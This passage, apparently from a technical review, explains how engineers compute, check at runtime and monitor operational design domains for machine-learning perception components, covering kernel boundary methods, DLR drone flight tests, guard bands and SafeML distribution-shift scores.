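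A new record from the same conditions then has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues checked this on artificial regions with known boundaries. A budget of 1 per cent gave observed rates of 0.6 to 1.1 per cent, a budget of 5 per cent gave 4.9 to 5.2 per cent, and a budget of 10 per cent gave 9.9 to 10.4 per cent.

The guarantee holds only on average over all normal records. If night flights make up 5 per cent of the records and are thinly spread, a boundary allowed to exclude 10 per cent of normal records could exclude all of them. The guarantee also depends on future records resembling the held-out ones, and it does not limit how many bad conditions fall inside the boundary.

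Calibration matters because a fixed threshold can fail badly. In an artificial test with five variables, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly classed 86 per cent of the outside points as inside. This happened because many anchors each contributed a little affinity, which raised the combined value well above 0.5 even far from the true region.

Christensen and colleagues also compared methods by how well their scores separated inside from outside, with 1,000 anchors and a measure on which 1 is perfect (the area under the precision–recall curve):

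| True region | Kernel method | One-class support vector machine | Gaussian mixture | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one corner cut off | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Ring with a hole | 0.990 | 0.817 | 0.998 | 0.901 |
| Two separate discs | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.482 |
| Banana shape | 0.970 | 0.337 | 0.983 | 0.332 |
| Region in five variables | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.632 |

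The Gaussian mixture, an older method that describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, scored higher than the kernel method on every region. The researchers do not claim that their method is the most accurate. The reasons to use it are its reproducibility, its handling of known bad points and its calibrated threshold.

### The collision-avoidance test

The main practical test used two experimental versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The vertical version advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal version advises them to turn. Christensen and colleagues had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They could compare the computed boundary for each system with its ODD, which was known from earlier research. They used a million validation states per system. Half were drawn evenly from the known ranges, widened by 10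 per cent, and half were recorded states with random noise added.

With a false-exclusion budget of 10 per cent, the calibrated thresholds were 0.9923 and 0.9861. The results at those thresholds were:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Above 0.99 | 0.592 |
| Horizontal | Above 0.99 | 0.461 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted states that were inside the known ODD. Accepting every validation state would have given precisions of 0.789 and 0.738, so the boundary excluded most of the states outside the ODD. But both reference ODDs are boxes, with no relations between the variables. A boundary that stays close to records from inside a box will rarely extend far beyond it, so this comparison did not test whether the method can reproduce a more complicated shape.

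*Recall* is the share of states inside the known ODD that the boundary accepted. The vertical boundary therefore rejected about 41 per cent of the permitted validation states, and the horizontal one about 54 per cent. Used as a monitor, either boundary would raise an alarm in the states it rejected, although the written specification allows them.

These figures are consistent with the budget of 10 per cent because the budget applies to new states that resemble the records, while recall covers the whole permitted range, including large parts that no recorded aircraft had entered. The same would happen with the stop sign recogniser if engineers computed its boundary from GPS positions. The monitor would accept most new images from the roads where the test cars had driven, but refuse images from any German village far from those roads.

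Lowering the threshold raises the vertical system's recall only slightly, to 0.633 at the lowest positive threshold tested. The horizontal system's recall rose more, to 0.655. More records of the same kind would not help the vertical system much either, because at that threshold 5,000 of its records gave almost exactly the same recall as all 622,110. To accept more of the permitted range, the engineers would need records from the parts of the range that are missing from the data.

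A separate experiment tested whether the method could leave a hole. Christensen and colleagues excluded all states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of the same height and at most 8 seconds from their closest point. They built the boundary from 20,000 of the remaining records, and then measured how many held-out states from the excluded region each method wrongly accepted:

| Method | Share wrongly accepted |
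|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernel method | 0.042 |
| Kernel method with known bad points | 0.0055 |

The kernel method avoided most of the excluded region simply because it had no anchors there. For the last row, the researchers supplied 62,192 records from that region as bad points, and the algorithm narrowed 235 kernels in 4,389 steps. The very low error therefore applies to a region that somebody had already identified and sampled thoroughly. The exclusion was also artificial, since aircraft need a collision-avoidance system most when they are about to meet.

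The method also handles some kinds of variable poorly. It stores the system's previous advice as a number, so it treats advice 1 as closer to advice 2 than to advice 4, whatever the advice means. It also treats bearings of 179 degrees to the left and 179 degrees to the right as far apart, although they differ by only 2 degrees.

### Dense data and safe operation

The main objection, which Christensen and colleagues concede, is that the boundary shows where the records are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. It includes dangerous conditions that occur often in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded.

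The region the researchers excluded by hand covers only 2 per cent of the permitted area on a chart of height against time, but it held 10 per cent of the recorded states, so the records were about five times denser there than on average. Without the exclusion, each of those records could have served as an anchor, and the method would have placed two aircraft seconds from collision well inside the valid context.

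The known bad points solve this only in part, because they lower the affinity only where somebody has supplied an example. An unsafe region without examples may remain inside the boundary. The bad points also don't add variables that nobody recorded, such as air temperature in the hot-day example from Kaakai and colleagues. The researchers have not tested what happens when operating conditions differ from those during recording, or when some records are mislabeled.

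They reply that the boundary should be one piece of evidence in a wider safety argument, alongside exclusions written by experts. This is reasonable as long as the boundary can only add restrictions. For example, a monitor could require a state to both satisfy the written specification and lie near recorded data. The experts' rules would exclude common but dangerous conditions, and the computed boundary would exclude combinations the experts had not thought about.

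Other researchers define the ODD by safety from the start. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* treats it as the conditions in which using the component does not endanger the system, and learns a monitor that predicts when the system is about to leave them. *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features* (2024) likewise ties the ODD to safety and performance requirements. Defining the ODD this way answers the objection more directly, but engineers must then know how the system performed under each condition, which usually requires simulation or labelled failures. The kernel method can work from records of the conditions alone. Valot and colleagues use a simple combination of the two ideas, narrowing the helicopter's limits both where data are sparse and where the model performs badly.

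Expert exclusions cannot add permitted conditions that fall outside the boundary. To include those conditions, engineers have to collect data and test the component in them, then recompute the boundary.

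## Checking the specified conditions during operation

Once engineers have a boundary, written or computed, the system needs current values to compare with it. For each condition, the engineers choose a source for the value, turn the limit into a rule, allow for measurement error and decide what happens when the value is missing. Most of the work goes into making sure that the value is a measure of the quantity in the specification, while the comparison may take one line of code.

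### Turning a limit into a rule

The source should be independent of the component, so that one fault does not disable both. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues assume satellite navigation for the aircraft's position and inertial sensors for its attitude, neither of which uses the camera. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) is stricter, requiring trusted inputs for the monitor and a higher level of assurance than for the component it monitors. Learned components usually come with ordinary code that checks input ranges. If engineers put the monitor in that code, they would have to show that no failure of the learned part can also disable the monitor.

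At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (2024), generate the rules automatically. One of their examples is a drone whose camera looks for people on a landing site, and which must stay between 20 and 50 metres above the ground. Engineers enter the limits in a model of the ODD, and a program translates each one into RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor values. The same rules can check a recorded flight or run on board. For height, the program produces four of them:

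- alarm if the altitude is below 200 metres
- alarm if it is above 230 metres
- warning if it is below 205 metres
- warning if it is above 225 metres

These numbers differ from the ODD because the drone's autopilot records altitude above sea level, so the rules add 180 metres for the elevation of the ground. The autopilot also records altitude in millimetres. If nobody converts the units, a drone at 210 metres above sea level is logged as 210,000, and the monitor raises an alarm for the whole flight.

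That mistake is easy to notice, but an error in the ground height may not be. Suppose the drone flies at 215 metres above sea level over a hill that is 200 metres above sea level. Under the rules, it counts as 35 metres above the ground, but it is only 15 metres above the ground, which is outside the ODD. In its flight tests, DLR therefore subtracted the ground elevation at the drone's current position, taken from a terrain map. The map and the receiver must also measure height from the same reference surface. Satellite receivers calculate height above a smooth mathematical surface, while many maps use sea level. In Germany the two differ by roughly 40 metres, which is more than the drone's whole permitted height range.

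An engineer still has to match each condition to a column in the autopilot's records by hand, and a column with a plausible name may be the wrong one. One of the two files used for the drone contains attitude "setpoints", which in this autopilot are the controller's target angles. The drone's actual angle may differ from the target in a gust.

### The guard band

Even a correct rule can give the wrong answer near a limit, because every sensor has some error. The runway detector's ODD, for example, allows a lateral path angle of up to 4 degrees to either side. *LARD* (2023), the dataset paper that defines this range, measures the angle at the runway's aiming point, between the centre line and a line to the ground below the aircraft's nose. At 1 nautical mile (1,852 metres) along the centre line from the aiming point, 4 degrees corresponds to a sideways distance of

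L = 1,852 × tan 4° = 129.5 metres

Assume that the navigation system's sideways error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of 5 metres, and that its error in distance is negligible. The monitor reads 125 metres, or 3.86 degrees, which is inside the limit. If nothing else is known about the aircraft's position, its true sideways distance follows a normal distribution around the reading. The chance that it is really outside the limit is

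P = 1 − Φ((129.5 − 125) / 5) = 1 − Φ(0.9) = 0.18

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A monitor that accepted this reading would therefore have nearly a one in five chance of being wrong. For a reading exactly on the limit, the chance is 50 per cent, a figure that the testing company TÜV Rheinland also gives for laboratories that ignore measurement error.

Laboratories deal with this by using a *guard band*, a margin inside the limit in which they no longer accept a reading. To keep the chance of a wrong acceptance to 2.5 per cent, its width w must satisfy

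1 − Φ(w / σ) ≤ 0.025, so w ≥ 1.96 σ = 9.8 metres

The certification company Kiwa rounds the factor up to 2, and UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) uses the same width in an example with limits on both sides. A factor of 2 makes the guard band here 10 metres, so the monitor accepts readings up to 119.5 metres, or 3.69 degrees, and raises an alarm for the reading of 125 metres.

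The guard band is constant in metres but not in degrees:

| Distance from the aiming point | 4 degrees in metres | Highest accepted reading | The same reading in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 388.5 | 378.5 | 3.90 |
| 1 nautical mile | 129.5 | 119.5 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 nautical miles | 32.4 | 22.4 | 2.77 |

An engineer who worked out the margin at 3 nautical miles and then used 3.90 degrees for the whole approach would have almost no protection near the runway. At a quarter of a mile, 3.90 degrees is less than 1 metre inside the limit.

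The guard band also causes false alarms. An aircraft that is actually 122 metres to the side at 1 nautical mile is inside the ODD, but about 69 per cent of its readings would be above 119.5 metres. Widening the band means fewer missed detections of aircraft outside the ODD but more false alarms, whereas a more accurate sensor reduces both kinds of error.

This calculation covers random errors only. If the map places the runway 10 metres too far to one side, that error can use up the whole guard band, and averaging more readings will not remove it. A difference in definitions can cause a larger error. *LARD 2.0* (2026) narrows the range to 3 degrees and measures the angle from the landing threshold, where the runway begins, instead of the aiming point. If the aiming point is 305 metres beyond the threshold, an aircraft 1,852 metres before the threshold and 129.5 metres to the side is at 4.0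 degrees by the new definition but 3.4 by the old one. This difference is larger than the guard band at that distance, so the monitor and the training data have to use the same version of the specification.

### Missing values and time to react

If there is no sensor for a condition, or the sensor fails, nobody can confirm that the system is inside its ODD. Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the component then can't be used safely. A rule therefore needs a third result, "unknown", which the system treats like "outside".

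The wording of a rule affects whether it catches missing readings. "Raise an alarm if the altitude is above 230 metres" produces no alarm if altitude readings stop arriving. A safer rule is "trust the component only if a reading less than one second old lies between 200 and 230 metres". This rule still fails if a faulty sensor repeats its last value with a new time stamp. Engineers can detect that fault by comparing the sensor's readings with a second source.

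The people or systems that respond to an alarm also need time. The drone's warnings begin 5 metres inside its limits, so if it is climbing at 2 metres per second, it reaches the limit 2.5 seconds after the warning. Engineers have to add this margin for movement to the guard band, which allows for measurement error. If they used the same 5 metres for both, a measurement error of 5 metres could leave no time to react.

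### The DLR flight tests

DLR tested such a monitor in flight (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). The intended use is an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. A neural network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people. In the test, a six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi and mannequins for the people.

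The researchers set wider limits for the aircraft than for the network:

| Condition | Whole aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |
| Area | The airfield at Cochstedt | Four partly overlapping zones on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

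The detector's limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. People look smaller from higher up, speed can blur the picture, and a tilted camera shows a person from a different angle. The zones kept the drone over the airfield, where the background is fairly uniform.

RTLola rules checked height, speed and camera angle. A separate monitor compared the drone's position with the four zones and with a tube around the planned route. It also timed each leg of the route and found that the drone took too long to reach one waypoint. Another monitor checked image statistics such as brightness. A software switch marked the network's detections as trustworthy only if all these checks passed.

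The twelve flights, in October 2022, produced 6,993 images. Six of the flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres, at 15 metres per second or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled 587 randomly selected images by hand and compared the detector's results on all of them with those on images inside the limits for height, speed and angle:

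| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Images inside the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Precision here is the share of detections that matched a mannequin, and recall is the share of mannequins that the network found. The 587 images contained 684 labelled mannequins, so a recall of 0.51 means the network missed about 335 of them. Inside the limits, it still missed about 13 in every 100. The network can process up to 15 images per second, and a hovering aircraft could keep the site in view for several seconds, so the network would have more chances to find someone. But successive images are very similar, so if the network misses a person in one, it may also miss them in the next.

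The results support monitoring these conditions, but they are weaker evidence for the exact limits. Most of the flights outside the ODD were far outside it, and none was planned for 55 metres or a camera angle of 12 degrees. The detector may work well at 55 metres, or its performance may already fall at 45. The comparison also pools the three conditions, so it does not show how much each contributed.

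The tests also leave some practical questions open. The monitor and the network ran on the same on-board computer, although certification would require independent hardware. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the tests did not show whether an alarm would come early enough to stop a landing. On the last flight, the researchers blurred the pictures by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within their limits, so checking those limits would not detect the blur.

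### Monitors learned from examples

The DLR monitor raises an alarm when a value crosses a limit that people chose. Cluitmans (2025) argues in a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, that reacting to a violation is often too late. A learned monitor can instead check for signs that a violation is coming.

In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) propose a monitor that uses a sequence of observations to check whether a component is within its operational design domain (ODD), which they define in terms of safety. "Black-box" means that the method doesn't need access to the component's internals. They evaluated the monitor on an autonomous driving case study.

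A car with a learned lane-keeping component illustrates the idea. Engineers simulate many drives in different weather and on different roads. They record values that a real car could also measure, such as speed, steering angle and rainfall, and label each short sequence of values by whether the car left its lane soon afterwards. A learning algorithm then builds a monitor that predicts from such a sequence whether the car will soon leave its lane. Engineers leave out values such as the exact grip of the road, which a simulator can supply, because the monitor could not obtain them in a real car.

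The engineers next test the monitor on new simulated drives and compare its predictions with what happened, which is called *conformance testing*. They add each wrong prediction, or counterexample, to the training data and retrain the monitor. They repeat this until the error rate is low enough. The finished monitor might raise an alarm when rain is increasing and the steering corrections are getting larger, even though the rain and the steering angle are each within normal limits.

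A written rule can also give early warning if the movement is simple. Suppose an aircraft flies at 70 metres per second, parallel to the runway's centre line and 100 metres to one side. Its lateral path angle is 3.1 degrees at 1 nautical mile and reaches 4 degrees at 1,430 metres. A rule that calculates this can give six seconds' notice before the angle reaches 4 degrees. The case for learning is stronger when the danger depends on several conditions and nobody can write down how they interact.

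Rules are easier to verify than learned monitors. An engineer can read the four height rules for the drone, compare them with the specification and test every boundary. The evidence for a learned monitor is mostly statistical. If the monitor misses no warnings in 3,000 randomly chosen simulated drives that end in an exit, its true miss rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that real drives resemble the simulated ones. A small decision tree, like the one Cluitmans uses, is a partial exception because engineers can write it out as rules and see exactly when it will raise an alarm. They still need data to judge whether its thresholds are right.

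A learned monitor of this kind also needs examples of failure, which are rare and dangerous to collect on real roads. Engineers can get them from simulation. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) instead degrade existing data on purpose and label it by the effect on the component. For the stop sign recogniser, engineers could blur test images until it missed the signs, then train a monitor to recognise that amount of blur. The monitor would have no examples of failures whose causes the engineers had not thought to imitate. A written rule can be set without failure data, but its limit is then only a judgement, as it was in the DLR tests.

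A system could combine the two, using written rules for the fixed limits and a learned monitor to raise an alarm earlier. If the learned monitor missed something, the fixed limits would still apply. Torfah, who co-wrote *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, is also one of the main developers of RTLola.

### When recognising the context needs another model

Some conditions have no direct sensor. Torens, Gupta and colleagues give cloudiness and an urban environment as examples, and note that a sensor may have difficulty distinguishing cobblestones from concrete. A second network could be trained to recognise the condition from the camera image, but that network would also have a valid context. A rain classifier trained on German roads in summer may not recognise sleet, and checking whether the classifier is in its valid context might require a third model.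 Christensen and colleagues avoided neural detectors in their boundary method for this reason.

The problem is worse when the stop sign recogniser and the rain classifier share a camera. Suppose the recogniser misses the sign in 10 per cent of rainy images, and the classifier misses the rain in 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, both occur in 1 per cent of rainy images. If the same drops on the lens cause both errors, they could coincide in up to 10 per cent. The classifier would then miss the rain in every rainy image where the recogniser misses the sign, and those are the images the engineers added it to catch.

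A separate physical sensor can end the regress. A rain sensor also has a valid context, but it consists of a few conditions, such as a temperature range, that engineers can test and check without another learned model. However, the sensor may measure something slightly different from the specified condition. It detects water on the windscreen, while the recogniser is affected by the rain between the car and the sign.

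Engineers can also replace the learned model with a simple calculation. One ODD language that Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe has a "DETERMINE" statement, which could define light rain by drop size and rainfall rate. For daylight, a program can calculate the sun's height from date, time and position. A dirty lens does not affect this calculation, but the program will report daylight in a tunnel. Such mistakes are predictable, so engineers can list them and add a map of tunnels or a light sensor.

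Weather services and other external sources provide data on conditions that the vehicle can't measure, but this data may be too old or too coarse. A report from an airport 20 kilometres away could miss a shower over the road, and a report from an hour ago could miss one that has just begun. Receiving the data also requires a working radio connection. The monitor therefore has to check the data's age and location, and treat the condition as unknown when either is unsuitable.

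People can sometimes judge whether the specified conditions hold. A pilot can see fog and switch the component off, but Torens, Gupta and colleagues note that supervising the ODD adds to the pilot's workload. A vehicle without a driver or remote operator has nobody to make this judgement.

Simulation helps to test these arrangements. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe a later DLR system that simulates daylight, rain, snow and fog and monitors the ODD during the simulation. The monitor can read the rainfall exactly because it is a setting in the simulator, but a real aircraft still needs a rain sensor, a weather report or a person to provide it.

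If none of these sources is good enough, a learned weather classifier may still be useful as an additional check. The system could withdraw permission when the classifier detects rain, but never grant permission because it detects none. The classifier's mistakes would then cause unnecessary alarms or leave the risk as it was without the classifier. The engineers would still lack evidence that the road is dry, so they would have to assume in the safety argument that the component sometimes operates in rain.

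## Comparing incoming data with the training data

A rule can only check conditions that somebody has listed, which is why DLR's limits on height, speed and camera angle could not detect the tape on the drone's lens. A monitor can detect such a change by comparing incoming images with the training images. The engineers don't have to anticipate the tape, but they have to choose what to measure in each image, and this choice determines which changes the monitor can detect.

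### Checking one image at a time

The simplest monitor computes a few numbers for each image. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues use four, in a method adapted from DLR's:

- brightness, the average grey level;
- saturation, the average strength of the colours, which falls in haze;
- entropy, which measures how varied the grey levels are;
- edge content, the share of pixels where the grey level changes sharply, which falls when the picture is blurred.

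Entropy is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels with grey level i. A picture with a single grey level has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8.

The engineers compute the four values for every training image and fit a smooth distribution to each property. They then mark off the extreme quantiles, such as the outermost 1 per cent. During operation, the monitor flags an image if any of its four values falls in an extreme range.

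Using four properties increases the number of false alarms. If each property alone flags 1 per cent of ordinary images and they vary independently, together they flag 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9 per cent. In the test, they flagged 19 per cent of the 2,212 uncorrupted images. Excluding images from outside the landing cone lowers the rate only to about 18 per cent. None of the 79 runways in the test images was among the 22 in the training set, so ordinary differences between airports may explain many of the alarms. The detector was wrong on 21 per cent of flagged images and 20 per cent of unflagged ones.

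The monitor was more useful on images that the researchers had corrupted on purpose. The following table gives the percentage of images it flagged at each strength of corruption:

| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Changed brightness | 81 | 98 | 100 |
| Defocus blur | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| Fog | 40 | 79 | 95 |
| Frosted blur | 20 | 19 | 72 |

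Frosted blur imitates a view through frosted glass. At medium strength, it raised the share of images the detector got wrong from 20 to 39 per cent, but the monitor flagged no more images than it did without corruption. This is probably because the effect mainly moves pixels short distances, which hardly changes the average brightness or the mix of grey levels.

Separate checks, like a box-shaped boundary, accept an unusual combination of values, such as a bright image with few edges, if each value is common on its own. Engineers can check the four values together with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image is from the training average and accounts for correlations between the properties. But even a joint check of these properties would probably not detect the stop sign recogniser's move into France.

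### Comparing a window of images

Some changes don't make any single image unusual. A training set for German roads contains dark pictures taken at dusk, so one dark picture shouldn't trigger an alarm. But fifty dark pictures in a row at noon may mean that the camera's exposure control has failed. To detect this, a monitor has to compare a group of recent inputs, called a *window*, with the training data.

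*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general method for comparing incoming data with the training data. During development, engineers choose features such as brightness and store the *empirical distribution function* of each one, F_train(x), which is the share of training values that are at most x. During operation, a monitor collects inputs in a buffer and computes the same function for them, F_op(x). It then measures the distance between the two functions. If the distance is small, the system continues to use the component. If it is large, the system asks a person to take over or uses another fallback. If it is in between, the monitor can collect more data before deciding. The method doesn't need the correct answers for the new inputs.

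The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest vertical gap between the two functions:

D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_op(x)|

The *Wasserstein distance* is the total area between them:

W = ∫ |F_train(x) − F_op(x)| dx

For two sets of equal size, the Wasserstein distance is also the average difference between their values after sorting. Take five training images and five new ones, with brightness measured from 0 to 1:

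| Position after sorting | Training | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Three of the five new values, but none of the training values, are at or below a brightness of 0.35. The gap between the two proportions there is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, the largest anywhere, so D = 0.6. The differences add up to 0.70, so W = 0.70 / 5 = 0.14.

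If the three darkest new images each become darker by 0.20, D stays at 0.6 because the same number of images lie below the training range, but W rises to 0.26. The Wasserstein distance therefore also measures how far the values have moved. However, it depends on the feature's units, so engineers must rescale the features before comparing or averaging their distances.

Aslansefat and colleagues justify such distances with a result about classifiers. A classifier that relies on a feature makes errors when two classes overlap on it, and the amount of overlap sets an upper limit on the error rate. They then replace the two classes with the training data and the field data. This measures how easily somebody could tell the two datasets apart, not how often the model is wrong on the new data, so evidence for a link with accuracy has to come from experiments.

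One of these experiments used artificial data with two classes that no straight line can separate. For four flexible classifiers, the accuracy estimated from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was within 0.07 of the lowest accuracy in ten rounds of testing. For a linear classifier, the estimate was 0.77, while the true accuracy averaged 0.59 and fell as low as 0.51. The linear classifier's errors came from its poor fit to the data, which a comparison of datasets can't measure.

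Single pixels make poor features for comparing images because the same pixel may show sky in one picture and a sign in the next. Researchers usually use the numbers that the network computes in one of its last layers instead. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* demonstrates the method on traffic signs and on people in photographs. In both, artificially corrupted images were much farther from the training data than ordinary test images were, with every distance measure tested. But the comparison then depends partly on the model, so it may miss changes that don't affect the network's features. Dario and colleagues would classify such a check with the output checks.

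### Choosing the number of samples and the threshold

*Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that SafeML is one of the few methods that the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites for measuring uncertainty in machine learning. It adds that tuning the threshold remains a challenge. The original SafeML proposal didn't specify how many inputs the buffer should hold or what distance should trigger an alarm.

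*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) develops a procedure for both and tests it in CARLA, a driving simulator, using an autopilot with three driving styles. The "safe" driver stayed 30 per cent below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, the "moderate" driver drove at the limit and ignored half the signs, and the "dangerous" driver went 30 per cent over the limit and ignored them all. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings of all three and then monitored it.

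To find the number of samples, they used *power analysis*, which calculates how much data a test needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. They measured the difference between their training and test sets in standard deviations, and the largest sample size the analysis returned was 91. With the usual textbook settings, 91 samples are enough to detect a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations four times out of five. They multiplied 91 by a safety factor of 1.3 to get about 120 samples, which matched their batches of 4 seconds at 30 frames per second. Both datasets came from development, so 120 samples may not be enough to detect a smaller change in the field.

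To find the threshold, they compared correctly and incorrectly classified test data with the training data. For the classifier they chose, the average distances were:

| Distance from the training data | Correctly classified | Incorrectly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| Wasserstein | 0.000032 | 0.000143 |

Sample size affects the distance, and there were far fewer incorrect points than correct ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison with samples of equal size. The incorrect points were still farther away. The researchers used the distance of the incorrect points as the initial threshold and raised it in steps of 0.1 standard deviations, counting correct and false alarms at each step.

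Every distance tested except Kolmogorov–Smirnov had a suitable threshold for the moderate driver. For the dangerous driver, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. Two other simulated towns gave similar results. The test was also easier than real use, because a batch counted as good if the classifier got at least 80 per cent of it right and as bad only if the classifier got everything wrong. A batch that was 40 per cent right counted as neither, although an operator would want an alarm for it.

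Farhad and colleagues also applied the procedure to a public collection of German traffic signs. They left one kind of sign out of the training data, so most of the network's errors were on that sign. With enough samples, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. This result is encouraging for detecting a new kind of sign, but it is little evidence that the procedure can detect errors on familiar ones.

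### From a distance to an expected error

An alarm threshold gives only a yes or no. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) converts the distance between the incoming data and the training data into a score between 0 and 1, defined as the expected share of wrong answers. Engineers can then set a stricter limit on the score in some places, such as near schools.

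To learn how distance relates to error, the engineers need batches on which the model does well and batches on which it does badly. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes how to make them from the German traffic sign images:

1. Select half of the images at random. Apply one corruption, such as blur, to the first 75 per cent of them and another, such as fog, to the last 75 per cent. Half of the selected images then have both corruptions.
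2. Form 1,500 batches of 50 images with steadily decreasing accuracy, by changing the mix of images that the model gets right and wrong.
3. Take the features from the network's second-to-last layer and reduce them with *principal component analysis*. This method replaces correlated features with a smaller number of uncorrelated combinations. Keep enough combinations to account for at least 85 per cent of the variation.
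4. Measure the distance between each batch and the training data.
5. Fit a quadratic curve that gives the error rate for each distance.

In the 2023 paper, step 3 reduced 100 features to 11. The program computes a distance for each remaining feature and averages the distances. During operation, it looks up this average on the curve to get a score, which is 0 for any distance below the smallest in the calibration data and 1 for any distance above the largest. A window slightly beyond the calibration data therefore gets the same score as one far beyond it.

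Farhad and colleagues calibrated their curve on images with frost and fog, then tested it on new images with a score of 0.5 as the limit. With the same two corruptions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected 11 batches, all correctly, and missed 1 bad one. With motion blur and defocus, which were not in the calibration data, it rejected 13 batches, 5 of them wrongly, and missed none. There were few bad batches, so these results are only a rough guide.

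A larger comparison used a limit of 0.4. The fitted curve rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15. The fixed threshold from 2022 rejected 89, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97. The fitted curve was clearly better here, but it was tested on the same corruptions used to calibrate it.

### What a score of 0.44 means

Fraunhofer IESE then tried the score on two pairs of datasets, with ten batches from each. The traffic sign model received images of house numbers, and a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, received street scenes from Cityscapes:

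| Data | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (familiar) | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| House numbers (unfamiliar) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| COCO (familiar) | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Cityscapes (unfamiliar) | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Seven of the ten traffic sign batches scored exactly 0. The high scores for house numbers are also reasonable, because a model that can only output types of traffic sign is wrong about every house number. The average score for Cityscapes, 0.44, is harder to interpret. By definition, it should mean that the detector is wrong about 44 per cent of the time.

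That conclusion would not be justified, because the curve records how often the model failed on corrupted images at a given distance, while Cityscapes contains ordinary, mostly sharp pictures with different subjects and viewpoints. Images that differ in content may be at the same distance but lead to far fewer errors, or to more. Fraunhofer IESE gives no error rate for the detector on Cityscapes that could settle this. It is also unclear what counts as an error when a detector finds four of five people in a picture. Farhad and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs adapting for tasks without a simple right or wrong answer.

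The score of 0.44 is also not the probability that the system is outside its valid context. The 2023 paper describes the score in one place as the likelihood of out-of-distribution samples and in another as expected inaccuracy. These are different quantities, because a model can be entirely outside its valid context and still be right most of the time.

An operator can conclude that the street scenes differ from the training data more than ordinary COCO pictures do, and consistently so, since all ten batches scored well above the highest COCO score. This is a good reason to label some street scenes and measure the detector's accuracy on them. Until then, the operator has no evidence that the detector works there. The response to the score also depends on the chosen limit. A limit of 0.3 would reject all ten Cityscapes batches, while the 0.5 used in the 2023 paper, which Farhad and colleagues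 call arbitrary, would accept them all.

### Short and long windows

A longer window can detect smaller shifts but takes longer to fill. The figures in the rest of this discussion of windows are textbook calculations, not results from the SafeML papers. If the training set is very large and the new inputs are independent, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of inputs in the window. This limit is 0.19 for 50 inputs and 0.06 for 500.

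Suppose half of the training images are darker than a certain grey level. A window of 50 images raises an alarm if more than 69 per cent of them are darker than that level. For a window of 500, the threshold is 56 per cent, so the longer window can detect a much smaller change.

But when a change occurs, the window still contains old images. If a share s of the window comes from the new context and the true gap between the contexts is g, the gap in the window is about s × g. The following table gives the approximate number of new images needed to reach the limit, and the delay for a monitor that receives 10 images per second and repeats the test with each new image:

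| True gap between the contexts | Window of 50 | Window of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no overlap) | 10 images, 1 second | 30 images, 3 seconds |
| 0.3 | 32 images, 3 seconds | 101 images, 10 seconds |
| 0.1 | Usually not detected | 304 images, 30 seconds |

A car at 70 km/h travels almost 600 metres during a 30-second window of incoming data. A short window is better for detecting a sudden, large change, such as a camera fault, and a long one is better for detecting a small, lasting change. A system can run both, but it will raise more false alarms.

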